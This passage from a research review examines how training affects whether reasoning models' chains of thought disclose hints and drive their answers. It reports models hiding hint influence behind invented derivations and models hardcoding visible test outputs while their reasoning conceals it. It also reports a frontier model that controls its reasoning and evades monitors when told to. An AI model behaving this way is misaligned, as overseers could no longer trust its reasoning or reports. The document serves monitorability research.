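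Xiong and colleagues investigated when this happens. They started with Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to write long reasoning, and trained copies of each for 800 GRPO steps on mathematics, code, science, instruction-following or mixtures of these. Instruction-following tasks ask for a response that meets explicit constraints, which a program can check. The reward depended on success at the task, plus a small bonus for formatting the reasoning correctly.

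At successive checkpoints, they added hints to test questions and asked a separate model, the monitor, whether each response's reasoning showed that the hint had influenced the answer. The score for a question is

score = true-positive rate × true-negative rate.

The true-positive rate is the share of hint-driven answers that the monitor catches. The team corrects for responses that would have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 10% of the time without the hint and 50% with it. The hint then accounts for 80% of the hinted answers, since (0.5 − 0.1)/0.5 = 0.8. If the monitor flags 40% of the responses that give the hinted answer, the true-positive rate is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The true-negative rate is the share of responses that the monitor correctly does not flag, averaged over responses to prompts without the hint and responses that did not give the hinted answer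 despite the hint. If that rate is 0.9, the score is the product of the two rates, 0.45. The score is 0 if the model never acknowledges hints or if the monitor flags every response.

The table shows the average change for the two models on science, code and general-knowledge questions:

| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further change in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
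| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction-following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early regardless of the training data, but its size varied a lot. Training on mathematics raised the average score by 0.11 and then lowered it by 0.04, while training on instruction-following raised it by 0.17 and then by another 0.03. Some individual scores fell. When Qwen3-4B was trained on science, its score dropped slightly on science questions and considerably on code.

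The team's way of measuring gains exaggerates the contrast between early and late training. The early figure is the best score at any checkpoint in the first 300 steps, so random variation between checkpoints pushes it up. The later figure is measured from that peak, so the same variation can make it look as if progress stopped. A loss of 0.04 is too small to show that further training on mathematics reduced disclosure.

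The set of scored questions also changes during training. The method skips any question on which the hint had no effect, so if a model learns to resist easy hints, its later score comes only from the questions where hints still affect its answer. The model may have disclosed hints more or less often on those questions from the start.

The evidence that instruction-following data helps is mixed. This data gave the best early gain, and adding it to the other data raised the highest score from 0.542 to 0.633 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.420 to 0.500 for the DeepSeek model. But when the DeepSeek model trained on instruction-following data alone, its highest score was 0.388, lower than the 0.420 it reached with the other data alone.

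The team also tried 600 steps on the other three kinds of data followed by 600 on instruction-following. This produced the highest scores, 0.639 and 0.566. These models trained for 1,200 steps, compared with 800 for the others, so the extra training could explain some of the difference. A fairer comparison would have been with models trained for another 600 steps on the original mixture.

Models did not reliably disclose more as they improved at the tasks. Across checkpoints, accuracy correlated positively with the monitorability score for some combinations of model and subject and negatively for others. On mathematics, for example, the correlation was positive for the DeepSeek model and negative for Qwen3-4B.

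### Narrower outputs and attention to the prompt

Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to two changes inside the models. The first is lower entropy, meaning the model concentrates its probability on fewer possible next tokens. Checkpoints with lower entropy usually had higher monitorability scores, with a correlation of about −0.82 for the DeepSeek model on MedQA. The researchers suggest that RLVR narrows the model's responses to a smaller set of reasoning patterns, which are easier to monitor.

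Narrowing by itself does not necessarily increase disclosure. If a model acknowledges a hint in 70% of its responses, concentrating on its most common pattern could raise that to nearly 100%. If it acknowledges the hint in only 10%, the same process could remove the acknowledgements, as may have happened with the loan officer. This could help explain why the gains depend on the starting model and the data, but the experiments did not test this explanation.

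The second change concerns attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens. Checkpoints with higher monitorability scores tended to attend more to the prompt, both while writing the reasoning and while writing the answer. Attention from the answer to the reasoning was lower in these checkpoints. If the gains had come from answers relying more on the reasoning, we would expect it to be higher. The team therefore warns of a "false sense of monitorability", in which a model reports the contents of its prompt well but does not derive its answer from the reasoning it writes.

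This also suggests why instruction-following data might help. A model that learns to check its response against every constraint in the prompt may be more likely to comment on other things in the prompt, including a planted hint. But it might not become better at disclosing influences outside the prompt, such as a bias it learned in training.

However, these are correlations across checkpoints, and many properties of a model change together during training. Entropy usually falls over an RLVR run, so anything that rises over the same run will be negatively correlated with it. The attention measure also sums the weights on every token in a segment, so if training shortened the reasoning, the answer's total attention to it could fall, and its attention to the prompt could rise, without any change in how the model used either. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that attention to information does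 not show that the model used it.

They also tested reliance more directly, by changing the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and checking whether the answer changed to match. For Qwen3-4B, checkpoints with higher monitorability scores also followed the altered conclusions more often on most tasks, but the relationship was less consistent for the DeepSeek model. The Qwen result is hard to reconcile with the claim that greater reliance played little part in the gains. But the test changed only the conclusion, so a model could pass by copying the last line, and most of the reasoning came from a larger model. It is therefore unclear from these experiments whether reliance rose along with disclosure.

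### Length and difficulty

In a smaller experiment with the DeepSeek model on mathematics problems, raising the maximum response length during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens slightly improved accuracy but lowered the average monitorability score from 0.36 to 0.29. The team suggests that the longer limit allows redundant text, which is harder to monitor than the more concise reasoning produced under the shorter limit.

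Problem difficulty made a larger difference. After 400 steps, the average score was 0.39 with easy training problems, 0.36 with a mixture and 0.21 with hard ones. On mathematics questions, training on hard problems left the score at 0.06. Xiong and colleagues think the model solved hard problems too rarely for the reward to narrow its responses. But they defined hard problems as those solved in 1 to 8 of 16 attempts. If those counts apply to this model, most groups of 16 responses would contain both right and wrong answers, giving GRPO a signal to learn from.

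At test time, both models also disclosed hints more often on easier questions, such as small logic puzzles, than on harder ones. Jia and Mu found that errors in the reasoning carried through to the answer more often on harder tasks, so as tasks get harder, models may disclose less while relying more on their written reasoning. A model that cannot solve a problem may fall back on the hint and then write an argument for it. That argument could strongly affect the answer while concealing that the answer came from the hint.

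### Four checkpoints of Olmo-3

Researchers can also use Olmo-3's public checkpoints to look for the training stage at which disclosure changes. For an informal blog post, Dhoot tested the base model and the checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR. He put a wrong answer in a block of metadata above each of 100 multiple-choice questions that the models could usually answer, and sampled 20 responses per question from each checkpoint.

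The SFT checkpoint followed the planted answer most often but was also the most open about doing so, concealing the answer's influence in 43% of the responses that followed it. In about half of the responses Dhoot examined at this stage, the model worked out the correct answer, noted that the metadata disagreed, and gave the planted answer anyway. After DPO, the concealment rate rose above 50%. The model often changed a constant or dropped a minus sign partway through so that its calculation produced the planted answer.

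RLVR had little further effect on concealment. After RLVR, the model followed the planted answer slightly less often, at the lowest rate of the four checkpoints. When it did follow the planted answer, its reasoning often cited other metadata, such as the listed success rate, without mentioning that the metadata also contained the answer. This is only partial disclosure, because a reader would learn that the metadata mattered but not how.

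In this model, the stage with a final-answer reward neither caused nor fixed the concealment. The larger change came with DPO, which rewards preferred responses, and the people or models comparing responses may prefer a confident derivation to an admission that the answer came from the metadata. But each stage also used different data, as in Dalton's study of the same model family. Concealment is also measured only among responses that follow the hint, and that set changes as the model learns to resist hints.

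Xiong and colleagues found early gains where Dhoot found almost no change, but their measurements are not directly comparable. Dhoot measured only at the end of RLVR, so he could have missed an earlier rise and fall. He also used a single type of hint, and Zaman and Srivastava found that models acknowledge a professor's opinion much more readily than an answer in the metadata. With 16 responses sampled per question, Gemma acknowledged the professor at least once for nearly 90% of questions, while extra samples barely raised the rate for metadata hints. A model that acknowledged the hint in just 13% of its responses to each question would reach about the same 90% figure, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89. The figure therefore does not show that most responses acknowledged the hint.

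### Reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

These experiments used small models. The main public evidence for a current frontier model comes from its developer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The overview does not identify a training cause.

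OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on the test suite from *Monitoring Monitorability*, which includes hint tests as well as tasks where the monitor must work out what steps the model took or whether it broke a rule. When the monitor could read only the reasoning, Astra scored lower than Sol at most reasoning lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to shorter and less informative reasoning, including more responses with almost no reasoning. In three of the test environments, the gap largely disappeared when both models wrote longer reasoning of similar length.

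It remained in two other environments. One of them adds a patient's opinion to health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification, much as the loan officer's did. But Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did. A test of the reasoning alone would miss that disclosure, though a user would see it.

The system card also reports on controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about its own reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. Unlike in earlier models, this ability rose especially during reinforcement learning. OpenAI worries that a model that can control its reasoning may be able to hide things there. Astra sometimes evaded monitors in tests that instructed it to.

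OpenAI is still investigating why controllability rose. It is fairly confident that the training did not put significant direct pressure on the content of the reasoning, and quite confident that changes to the architecture are not responsible. The system card does not apply these two judgments to the fall in monitorability. OpenAI also found that the rise in controllability was correlated with a greater ability to answer without written reasoning.

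Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times. This lets a model do more computation before it writes each token, so it may need to write less. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were less concerned about Astra's reasoning than about other companies taking the technique further.

The erosion view roughly predicts this combination of shorter reasoning and better direct answering. But the two finished models being compared differ in many ways, and Astra's training graded it on safety and alignment as well as correct answers. Pressure to keep responses short, a better ability to answer without written reasoning, and the new architecture could each have led Astra to write less.

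## Rewarding reasoning that affects the answer

A final-answer reward does not reward a model for basing its answer on its reasoning. Researchers can add a reward for this and retrain the same model on the same task. If the model then relies more on its reasoning, the missing reward was at least one reason it had relied on it so little. That result would also be evidence against the explanation that the model could not write reasoning worth using.

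The test cannot by itself show that earlier training lowered a model's reliance on its reasoning, because a reward for reliance could raise it even in a model whose earlier training had not lowered it. Researchers also need a second measure of reliance, separate from the one they reward, because a model may find ways to raise its score without relying more on its reasoning.

### CIR and SR as rewards

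Yu and colleagues ran this test with their own two measures, CIR for the effect of truncating a chain and SR for how well a second model can follow it without the question. They trained on one of two combined rewards:

- outcome reward + β × CIR;
- outcome reward + α × SR.

To save computation, they measured CIR at ten points in each chain instead of at every token. When the reward included SR, they sampled four responses per question instead of eight. Weights of 1 gave the best balance between accuracy and the two measures.

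Suppose four responses to a question cover every combination of right or wrong answer and high or low SR. These are their GRPO advantages:

| Response | Outcome reward alone | With SR added |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, SR = 1 | +1 | +1.41 |
| Correct, SR = 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Wrong, SR = 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong, SR = 0 | −1 | −1.41 |

The combined reward favours the correct response with the clearer chain of thought, which the outcome reward alone cannot do. It also gives a correct answer with an unclear chain the same advantage as a wrong answer with a clear one.

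Both combined rewards led to higher CIR and SR than the outcome reward alone. Training on one measure generally raised the other too. This makes it less likely that the model was simply gaming the measure it was trained on, because SR depends on how a different model reads the text. Final accuracy stayed about the same. One run with the CIR reward seemed to end with slightly lower accuracy than the baseline, but three more runs with different random seeds matched the baseline after learning more slowly at first. The CIR reward also raised both measures in the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B.

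A model could earn the SR reward by copying the question into its chain. But scores also rose on SR−, the stricter version that discounts such copying, so copying does not explain the whole gain.

The experiment on o3-mini's worked explanations left open whether they had taught the model a method it lacked. The CIR and SR rewards, by contrast, contain no information about how to solve a task, so any better reasoning had to come from the model's own samples. So on some tasks the model could already write more useful reasoning, but the outcome reward had not selected it. This is evidence against the strongest form of the preservation view. On tasks where the starting model almost never succeeded, the added rewards did not reliably improve accuracy.

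The published chains are less impressive than the scores. The outcome-trained model had only listed the operations, while after training with either reward the model wrote out a grid of numbers after each one. But in the two chains, the same operations on the same grid lead to different final results, so at least one chain is wrong. On a small sudoku, the SR-trained model still showed no working.

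In another task, the model must find the smallest number of swaps that makes a string of ones and zeros alternate. The CIR-trained model wrote two lists of apparently arbitrary numbers, including 992 and 689, and then gave 557 as the answer. A chain like this can still have a high CIR, because the answer appears only in the last line.

### Shuffling the steps

A different group, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, argue that truncation and inserted errors confuse two things. Both change the information in the chain, so a change in the answer may reflect the lost or false information and not the model's use of the reasoning. Their alternative keeps every step and changes only the order. They score each response as follows:

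1. They split the chain at line breaks and treat each non-empty line as a step.
2. They shuffle the steps twice at random, and reject orders too close to the original. The cut-off is a Kendall correlation of 0.3, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. In a four-step chain, the order 2, 1, 4, 3 has a correlation of 0.33, so they would draw again.
3. They give a frozen copy of the starting model the question and the original chain, and record the average log-probability, ℓ, of the tokens in the answer. They repeat this with each shuffled chain.
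4. They calculate how far the shuffling lowered it: F = ℓ(original) − ½ [ℓ(shuffle 1) + ℓ(shuffle 2)].

If ℓ is −0.1 for the original chain and −0.5 and −0.9 for the shuffled ones, F is 0.6. Shuffling has lowered the typical probability of an answer token from about 0.90 to 0.50.

The team then ranks the correct responses to each question by F and gives them evenly spaced bonuses, from −0.3 for the lowest to +0.3 for the highest. With five correct responses, the bonuses are −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. Wrong responses get no bonus, so a correct response always gets a higher reward than a wrong one.

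Ranking the values of F was essential. With raw values and a weight of 1, accuracy on unseen tasks averaged 34.5% across five difficulty levels, below the 38.0% for the outcome reward alone. With ranks and the same weight, it averaged 39.8%.

### Accuracy on trained and unseen tasks

The CRoS team trained Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, on two kinds of puzzle from ReasoningGym. In the first, the model answers questions about relationships among siblings, friends and colleagues. In the second, Survo, it fills in a grid so that the rows and columns add up to given sums. The team tested the model on new puzzles of both kinds and on five unseen tasks where written reasoning had improved accuracy.

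They compared CRoS with four other additions to the outcome reward: CIR, SR, early answering and adding mistakes. Early answering rewards each truncation that changes the answer, and adding mistakes rewards each inserted error that changes it. The last column gives the share of hint-driven answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint.

| Reward | Trained tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen tasks, trained on Survo alone | Hint acknowledged |
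|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.0% | 37.0% | 37.0% | 20.2% |
| Outcome | 34.5% | 41.8% | 39.2% | 18.8% |
| Outcome + CIR | 32.5% | 34.2% | 43.4% | 10.7% |
| Outcome + SR | 31.0% | 43.8% | not reported | 13.3% |
| Outcome + early answering | 33.0% | 34.2% | 29.0% | 4.8% |
| Outcome + adding mistakes | 34.5% | 43.0% | 33.8% | 16.1% |
| Outcome + CRoS | 34.5% | 46.8% | 45.0% | 34.0% |

On unseen tasks, CRoS led the outcome reward by 5 points when tested on 100 questions per task. With 500 questions per task, the lead shrank to 1.3 points (44.9% against 43.6%) and averaged 1.7 points across the five difficulty levels. A larger Gemma model with 12 billion parameters gained 2 points at the default difficulty. CRoS may well improve accuracy, but probably by less than 5 points, and the paper does not show how much results vary between training runs.

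The team also reports better reasoning, measured by CoT-Pass@K, which counts only attempts where a judge model accepts both the reasoning and the answer. Averaged over different numbers of attempts, the score was 43.4% with CRoS and 41.4% with the outcome reward. For single attempts, the judge accepted the reasoning behind about 42% of correct answers before any training, and the share was about the same after training with either CRoS or the outcome reward. CRoS therefore produced more correct answers, but by this measure the reasoning behind them was no more reliable.

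In the CRoS team's experiments, the CIR reward did not consistently harm accuracy, but it made accuracy depend more on the training data. It lowered accuracy on unseen tasks by 7.6 points, and unlike the CRoS advantage, this deficit persisted in the larger test. On the tasks used for training, the loss was only 2 points. That smaller loss is easier to reconcile with the finding by Yu and colleagues that a CIR reward preserves accuracy, because they also measured accuracy on the tasks they trained on. After training on Survo alone, the CRoS team's CIR model beat the outcome-trained model on unseen tasks by 4.2 points.

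The two groups also used the reward differently. Yu and colleagues added CIR to every response, including wrong ones, and limited Qwen2.5-3B to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. The CRoS team added it only to correct responses and allowed Gemma up to 4,096 tokens. When the team ranked the CIR scores and lowered the reward's weight to 0.3, as it did for CRoS, accuracy on unseen tasks rose from 34.2% to 39.4%. Much of the loss therefore came from how the team had combined the rewards.

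### What a high CRoS score measures

CRoS uses the frozen starting model to score every chain, even late in training. F therefore measures how much the starting model's confidence depends on the order of the steps. The trained model could stop using its chain without changing F, as long as it still wrote the same text and gave the same answers.

Something close to this happened in the image-scoring experiment, where the trained 7B model's reasoning greatly helped the untrained model but barely affected the trained model's own scores. The frozen scorer does prevent a model from raising F by reading its chain erratically. But researchers would have to alter the chains and let the trained model answer to find out whether CRoS increased its reliance on them. Yu, Chen and colleagues instead tested accuracy, disclosure and whether the reasoning was correct.

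Sensitivity to order is also an imperfect measure of whether a model uses its reasoning. A model that adds up several independent quantities may need every line, but F would be close to zero because the lines could come in any order. F can also be high for the wrong reason. A chain may contain several rejected answers before the right one, so that shuffling leaves a rejected answer at the end. Garcia's small models often copied whatever answer came last, and a scorer that did the same would give this chain a high F.

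To show that CRoS is less sensitive to such cues, the team inserted a sentence revealing the answer at different points in a chain. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 for early answering, from 0.36 to 0.54 for adding mistakes, and from 0.07 to 0.12 for CRoS. But CRoS scores are smaller and on a different scale, and the highest is 1.7 times the lowest, compared with 1.5 times for adding mistakes. Training uses only the ranking of the scores, so the narrower absolute range gives little reason to prefer CRoS.

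The results on hints are stronger. CRoS raised acknowledgement of hints to 34.0%, and the next highest rate was the untrained model's, at 20.2%. Under a stricter count, where the reasoning had to name the hint's source or the answer it supplied, the rates were 26.0% for CRoS and 13.3% for the outcome reward. The team suggests that models are more likely to reveal a hint in their chain of thought when they rely on it more. That cannot be a general rule, because the other rewards for reliance all reduced acknowledgement, and nationality influenced the loan officer's decision through reasoning that never mentioned it.

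CRoS also made the model more sycophantic. Its sycophancy rate, averaged over the four kinds of hint, was 21.8%, compared with 13.9% after outcome training and 10.6% before training. If this is the rate at which answers follow a hint, multiplying it by the share of cases where the model doesn't acknowledge the hint suggests that about 14% of answers followed a hint without acknowledgement after CRoS, 11% after outcome training and 8% before training. After CRoS, an overseer would see a larger proportion of the cases where a hint influenced the answer, but might also miss more of them in total. The CRoS model was also less likely to decline unanswerable questions.

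### Earning the reward without useful reasoning

Truncation rewards changed what the models wrote. A separate model judged 52% of steps informative after outcome training, 41% with the early-answering reward and 31% with CIR. About 30% of the chains trained on either truncation reward explicitly derived their answer, compared with 74% for CRoS. Average chain length fell from 1,890 tokens after outcome training to 350 with early answering and 316 with CIR.

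The CRoS team suggests that the models learned to leave out useful information so that their answers became closer to guesses. If a model guesses among ten equally likely answers, a fresh guess after truncation differs from the original 90% of the time, and early answering counts each difference as reliance on the chain. By contrast, CIR is zero if the chosen answer has a probability of 0.1 at every point in the chain.

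Guessing also fits poorly with the models' accuracy on trained tasks, which stayed within 2 points of the outcome-trained model's. Both rewards are highest when the model would answer wrongly if stopped early but answers correctly at the end. A few vague lines followed by an answer can meet both conditions, much like the chain that ended in 557. Adding SR to the CIR reward increased the average length to 1,376 tokens and accuracy on unseen tasks to 38.2%, which was still lower than the accuracy with the outcome reward alone.

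The reward for adding mistakes caused a different problem, because a model that notices and corrects an inserted error loses the reward. After this training, 12% of chains contained words associated with self-correction, such as "wait", compared with 18% after outcome training. On Countdown, where the task is to combine given numbers to reach a target, the share of steps that tried out a calculation fell from 80% to 31%, whereas with CRoS it was 74%.

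A model that stops checking its work depends more on each earlier step. The reward therefore increased reliance on the reasoning, as intended, but did so by making the reasoning worse at catching mistakes.

### Changing the update instead of the reward

The part of a final-answer reward's gradient that improves answers after a given chain can also strengthen the direct path. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, keep the reward as it is and try to weaken this effect when they update the model. They tested four methods:

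- an update mask, which stops answer tokens from attending to the question during the update;
- a gradient mask, which leaves those connections in place but blocks the learning signal through them;
- CoT Gradient, which lets only the computation at the reasoning tokens change the weights directly;
- FACT, which disturbs the model's internal representation of the question in the direction that most harms the training objective, then trains the model under that disturbance.

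None of these methods forces the model to put the relevant information into words. Reasoning tokens can still attend to the question, so their activations may carry information from it that the text does not state. An answer token that cannot attend to the question could still get that information from those activations.

In the first experiment, Gemma3-1B solved arithmetic problems accompanied by a professor's guess that was right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses, and its accuracy levelled off near 75%. The team changed the guess either in the question or in the chain and compared the effects on the answer. As ordinary training went on, the effect of changing the question grew relative to the effect of changing the chain. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, changing the chain affected the answer about as much as changing the question,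 or more.

This is some of the clearest support for the erosion view, although the experiment gave the model a shortcut that was easy to use and usually right. The same final-answer reward had a different effect when the update changed, so the reward alone did not determine how much the model used its reasoning. CoT Gradient also considerably improved accuracy when the guess was wrong.

In the same experiment, all four methods also made the chain more likely to contain the professor's guess. The team treats this as a sign of disclosure, but this result is less convincing because whenever the guess is right, a chain that works out the correct answer will contain it too.

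In the second experiment, larger Gemma models repaired faulty programs and were rewarded for passing tests they could see. They often wrote a lookup table that returned the expected result for each visible test. Eventually nearly all the programs passed the visible tests, but only about 32% passed hidden ones. After ordinary training, the reasoning almost never showed the lookup table. CoT Gradient, the update mask and FACT made it appear there much more often, but did not stop the cheating. In one example, the model wrote that the program did not handle an empty list, then presented the lookup table in its reasoning as a "corrected version". A reader could detect the cheating from that code, but not from the explanation.

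The gradient mask made no such difference. Blocking the learning signal through one set of connections may have little effect when training can still improve the same shortcut through other weights.

Jia and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without hints, then added wrong hints at test time. The model trained with CoT Gradient was as accurate as the one trained ordinarily, and both followed hints about equally often. The model acknowledged the hints less often as ordinary training went on, but with CoT Gradient it kept acknowledging them at a high rate. The masks required too much compute to use at this scale.

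The team mainly measured reliance by the share of the answer's gradient that falls on the question or on the reasoning. They checked this measure by comparing two models on hinted science questions. The model that acknowledged hints more often (89.4% of the time, against 54.3%) also had a larger gradient share on its reasoning. But with only two models, an uninformative measure would rank them correctly half the time. The check also compares reliance with disclosure, and a model can have one without the other. A longer chain can also have a larger share just because it has more tokens. The tests that changed the professor's guess are therefore better evidence than the gradient shares.

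### Do gains on one measure carry over to others?

One way to check whether a reward has made a model rely more on its reasoning is to see whether different tests agree after training. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using three small models and two multiple-choice datasets. They sampled several chains for each question, scored them on one measure of faithfulness, and trained the model either to reproduce the best chain (SFT) or to prefer it to the worst (DPO). They then tested the model on the other measures. They didn't use reinforcement learning because calculating the scores during training would have required too much computation.

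Four of the measures altered the chain by truncating it, adding a mistake, replacing it with filler or paraphrasing it. Training on one of these improved another in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. If the measures were unrelated, we would expect about 36 in each set. The measures therefore seem somewhat related, but a gain on one is weak evidence of a gain on any other.

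Training on added mistakes made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues point out that the paraphrasing test rewards a model for keeping its answer when the wording changes, while the other three tests reward it for changing its answer when the chain changes. A model can become more responsive to changes in the text without learning which ones should affect its answer.

Combining trained models made this more visible. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, training on truncation raised the truncation score from 0.12 to 0.15, training on filler raised it to 0.17, and adding the weight changes from both runs raised it to 0.38. The paraphrasing score, which should be zero, moved from −0.02 to −0.04. The combined model's answers depended much more on having a complete chain and somewhat more on its exact wording.

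For a fifth measure, the team altered the model's weights instead of the text, making the model forget the knowledge behind one reasoning step, and checked whether the answer changed. Training on this measure carried over to the others most consistently, improving the measures based on the written chain in 47 of 55 comparisons. But it is hard to apply to mathematics or code, which most experiments on final-answer rewards use, because making a model forget a number or an operator in one step can damage the same operation everywhere else.

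## Experiments that could isolate the training cause

When a model's answers depend less on its reasoning after RLVR than before, at least four explanations are possible. The final-answer reward may have caused the drop. Any further training might also have caused it, because every update changes weights that the model uses both to write its reasoning and to read it. The model may have become better at answering directly, which many kinds of training can achieve. Or it may have changed how it writes, which alone can lower a measure such as CIR.

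Yu and colleagues addressed part of this problem with their direct-answer control. Separating all four explanations would require training matched copies of one model in several ways and testing them identically. The studies discussed so far have carried out parts of the experiment proposed below, but none has done all of it.

### A proposed experiment with six training groups

The starting model should be able to follow instructions but should not have gone through RLVR. Six groups of copies then train on the same questions in the same order:

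| Group | Training | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | The target is the correct answer alone | Better direct answering is enough to lower reliance |
| SFT on traces | The target is a worked solution and its answer | Any training that raises accuracy lowers reliance |
| RLVR with reasoning | The model reasons, and correct answers earn a reward | The final-answer reward lowers reliance |
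| RLVR without reasoning | The model answers at once, for the same reward | The accuracy gain did not need written reasoning |
| Random rewards | The model reasons, and chance decides the reward | Updates lower reliance whatever they reward |
| Blocked question | As in RLVR with reasoning, but answer tokens cannot attend to the question | The reward lowers reliance through the direct path |

Suppose reliance on the chain of thought falls after RLVR with reasoning. If it falls just as far after SFT on answers, at checkpoints with the same direct-answer accuracy, then a stronger direct path is enough to explain the fall, and the reward is only one way to strengthen that path. If reliance also falls after SFT on traces, the cause may be the gain in accuracy or the extra training. A similar fall under random rewards would suggest that the updates themselves are the cause. If reliance persists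 only when the question is blocked, the reward probably reduces reliance by training the answer tokens to use the question.

Researchers can also prompt the group trained without reasoning to reason after training, and measure how much its answers depend on that reasoning. Because its updates contained no reasoning tokens, any change in that dependence must come from the answer training.

A program should write the worked solutions used for SFT on traces. Solutions from a stronger model would bring in that model's style, and keeping only the starting model's successful attempts would again select traces by their final answers.

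**Difficulty.** Two suitable tasks are adding a list of 2 to 15 numbers and applying 1 to 10 operations to a small grid. Each would have three levels. At the easy level, the starting model already answers most questions correctly without reasoning. At the middle level, it can do so only after RLVR without reasoning. At the hard level, it is still far less accurate after that training than a model that writes out its steps.

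Researchers would need pilot runs to find these levels, because starting accuracy poorly predicts what a model can learn. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained two checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2 that each initially solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. With the same reward for correct answers, the best runs reached 8.5% from one checkpoint and 55% from the other.

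An additional set of runs would also vary the starting reasoning by applying ordinary RLVR to copies first trained on 64 worked solutions. Yu and colleagues found that this kind of preparation changed whether reliance rose or fell.

**Measurements.** At regular checkpoints, researchers would record four things on new problems:

- accuracy with no written reasoning;
- how often the answer follows a complete chain written for a slightly different question, such as the same sum with one number changed;
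- how the answer's probability changes as the chain grows, starting from zero tokens and with any stated answer removed;
- accuracy when the checkpoint answers from the starting model's reasoning, and when the starting model answers from the checkpoint's.

In the second test, every checkpoint should receive the same chains. Half should come from the program and half from the starting model, because the group trained on program-written solutions will be more used to that format. If reliance on the chain falls when a checkpoint receives its own chains but not when it receives the fixed ones, the model has changed how it writes chains but not how it uses them.

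### Random rewards as a control

In the random-reward group, a coin toss decides whether each response earns a reward. Mao and colleagues prove that if the toss is independent of the question, the response and everything earlier in training, the reward carries no information about which responses are correct. Replacing the answer-checking program with any other would not change the probability of any possible training run.

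Training on random rewards can still raise accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards in RLVR, describes an experiment where random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo-2 models gained little or got worse. One proposed explanation is that Qwen had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of a problem, it could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training on random rewards activates memorised answers. That would strengthen the direct path from question to answer, so a random-reward group tested on familiar problems could come to rely less on its chain of thought mainly because of memorisation, rather than because of training updates in general.

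Newly generated problems avoid this difficulty, but random rewards can still raise accuracy on them. Mao and colleagues used synthetic arithmetic problems and a checkpoint from early in OLMo-2's mid-training, a late phase of pretraining on more carefully chosen data. Accuracy started at 13.5% and rose by an average of 26.8 points over eight runs. Four of the runs finished between 59% and 77.5%, so the other four must have gained almost nothing on average.

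In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no evaluation exceeded 23%. The model cannot have improved by learning to solve the training questions, because there were none. It more likely began to use methods or formats it already knew. That could make it rely more or less on its reasoning, but the experiment did not measure this.

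The random-reward group therefore shows what updates do without information about correctness. Researchers should compare it with ordinary RLVR at similar levels of direct-answer accuracy as well as at the same step. They should also match the size of the updates. Under GRPO, there is no learning signal when all the sampled responses to a question are correct, so ordinary RLVR slows down as accuracy rises, while coin-toss rewards keep producing updates. One remedy is to reward as many responses to each question as were correct in a paired RLVR run, choosing them at random. The number of rewards would then depend on how hard the question is, which departs from the conditions of the proof, but the choice of response would still be random.

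*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) suggests that random rewards combined with GRPO's cap on the size of updates mainly change the entropy of the model's output. Researchers should record entropy in every experimental group, since a model that has become more certain of its answers may change them less often when the reasoning changes.

Mao and colleagues also separated the effect of the starting model from the effect of the responses it samples. They took one checkpoint from the end of pretraining and another from slightly later, then trained both on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. When the earlier checkpoint had written the responses, the later checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. When the later checkpoint had written them, the later checkpoint gained 13.7 points and the earlier one gained 2.9. Repeating this with correct rewards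 could show whether RLVR affects two starting models differently only because they write different reasoning.

### Blocking the question from the answer

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, provide the closest precedent for the blocked-question group. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to write a short chain of thought, then deleted the question and rewarded the chain according to how probable it made the correct answer. A matched model trained with the same settings but could still see the question when it answered. These were the accuracies:

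| Task | Before training | Question visible | Question deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| MMLU | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% |
| Sums of 15 numbers | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |

Deleting the question lowered scores by 3.6 points on average, mostly because of a drop on MMLU. When the team then corrupted each model's reasoning, the model that answered without the question lost 25 points more than the other model on ARC-Challenge, 11 more on SVAMP, and 4 to 5 more on GSM8K and MMLU.

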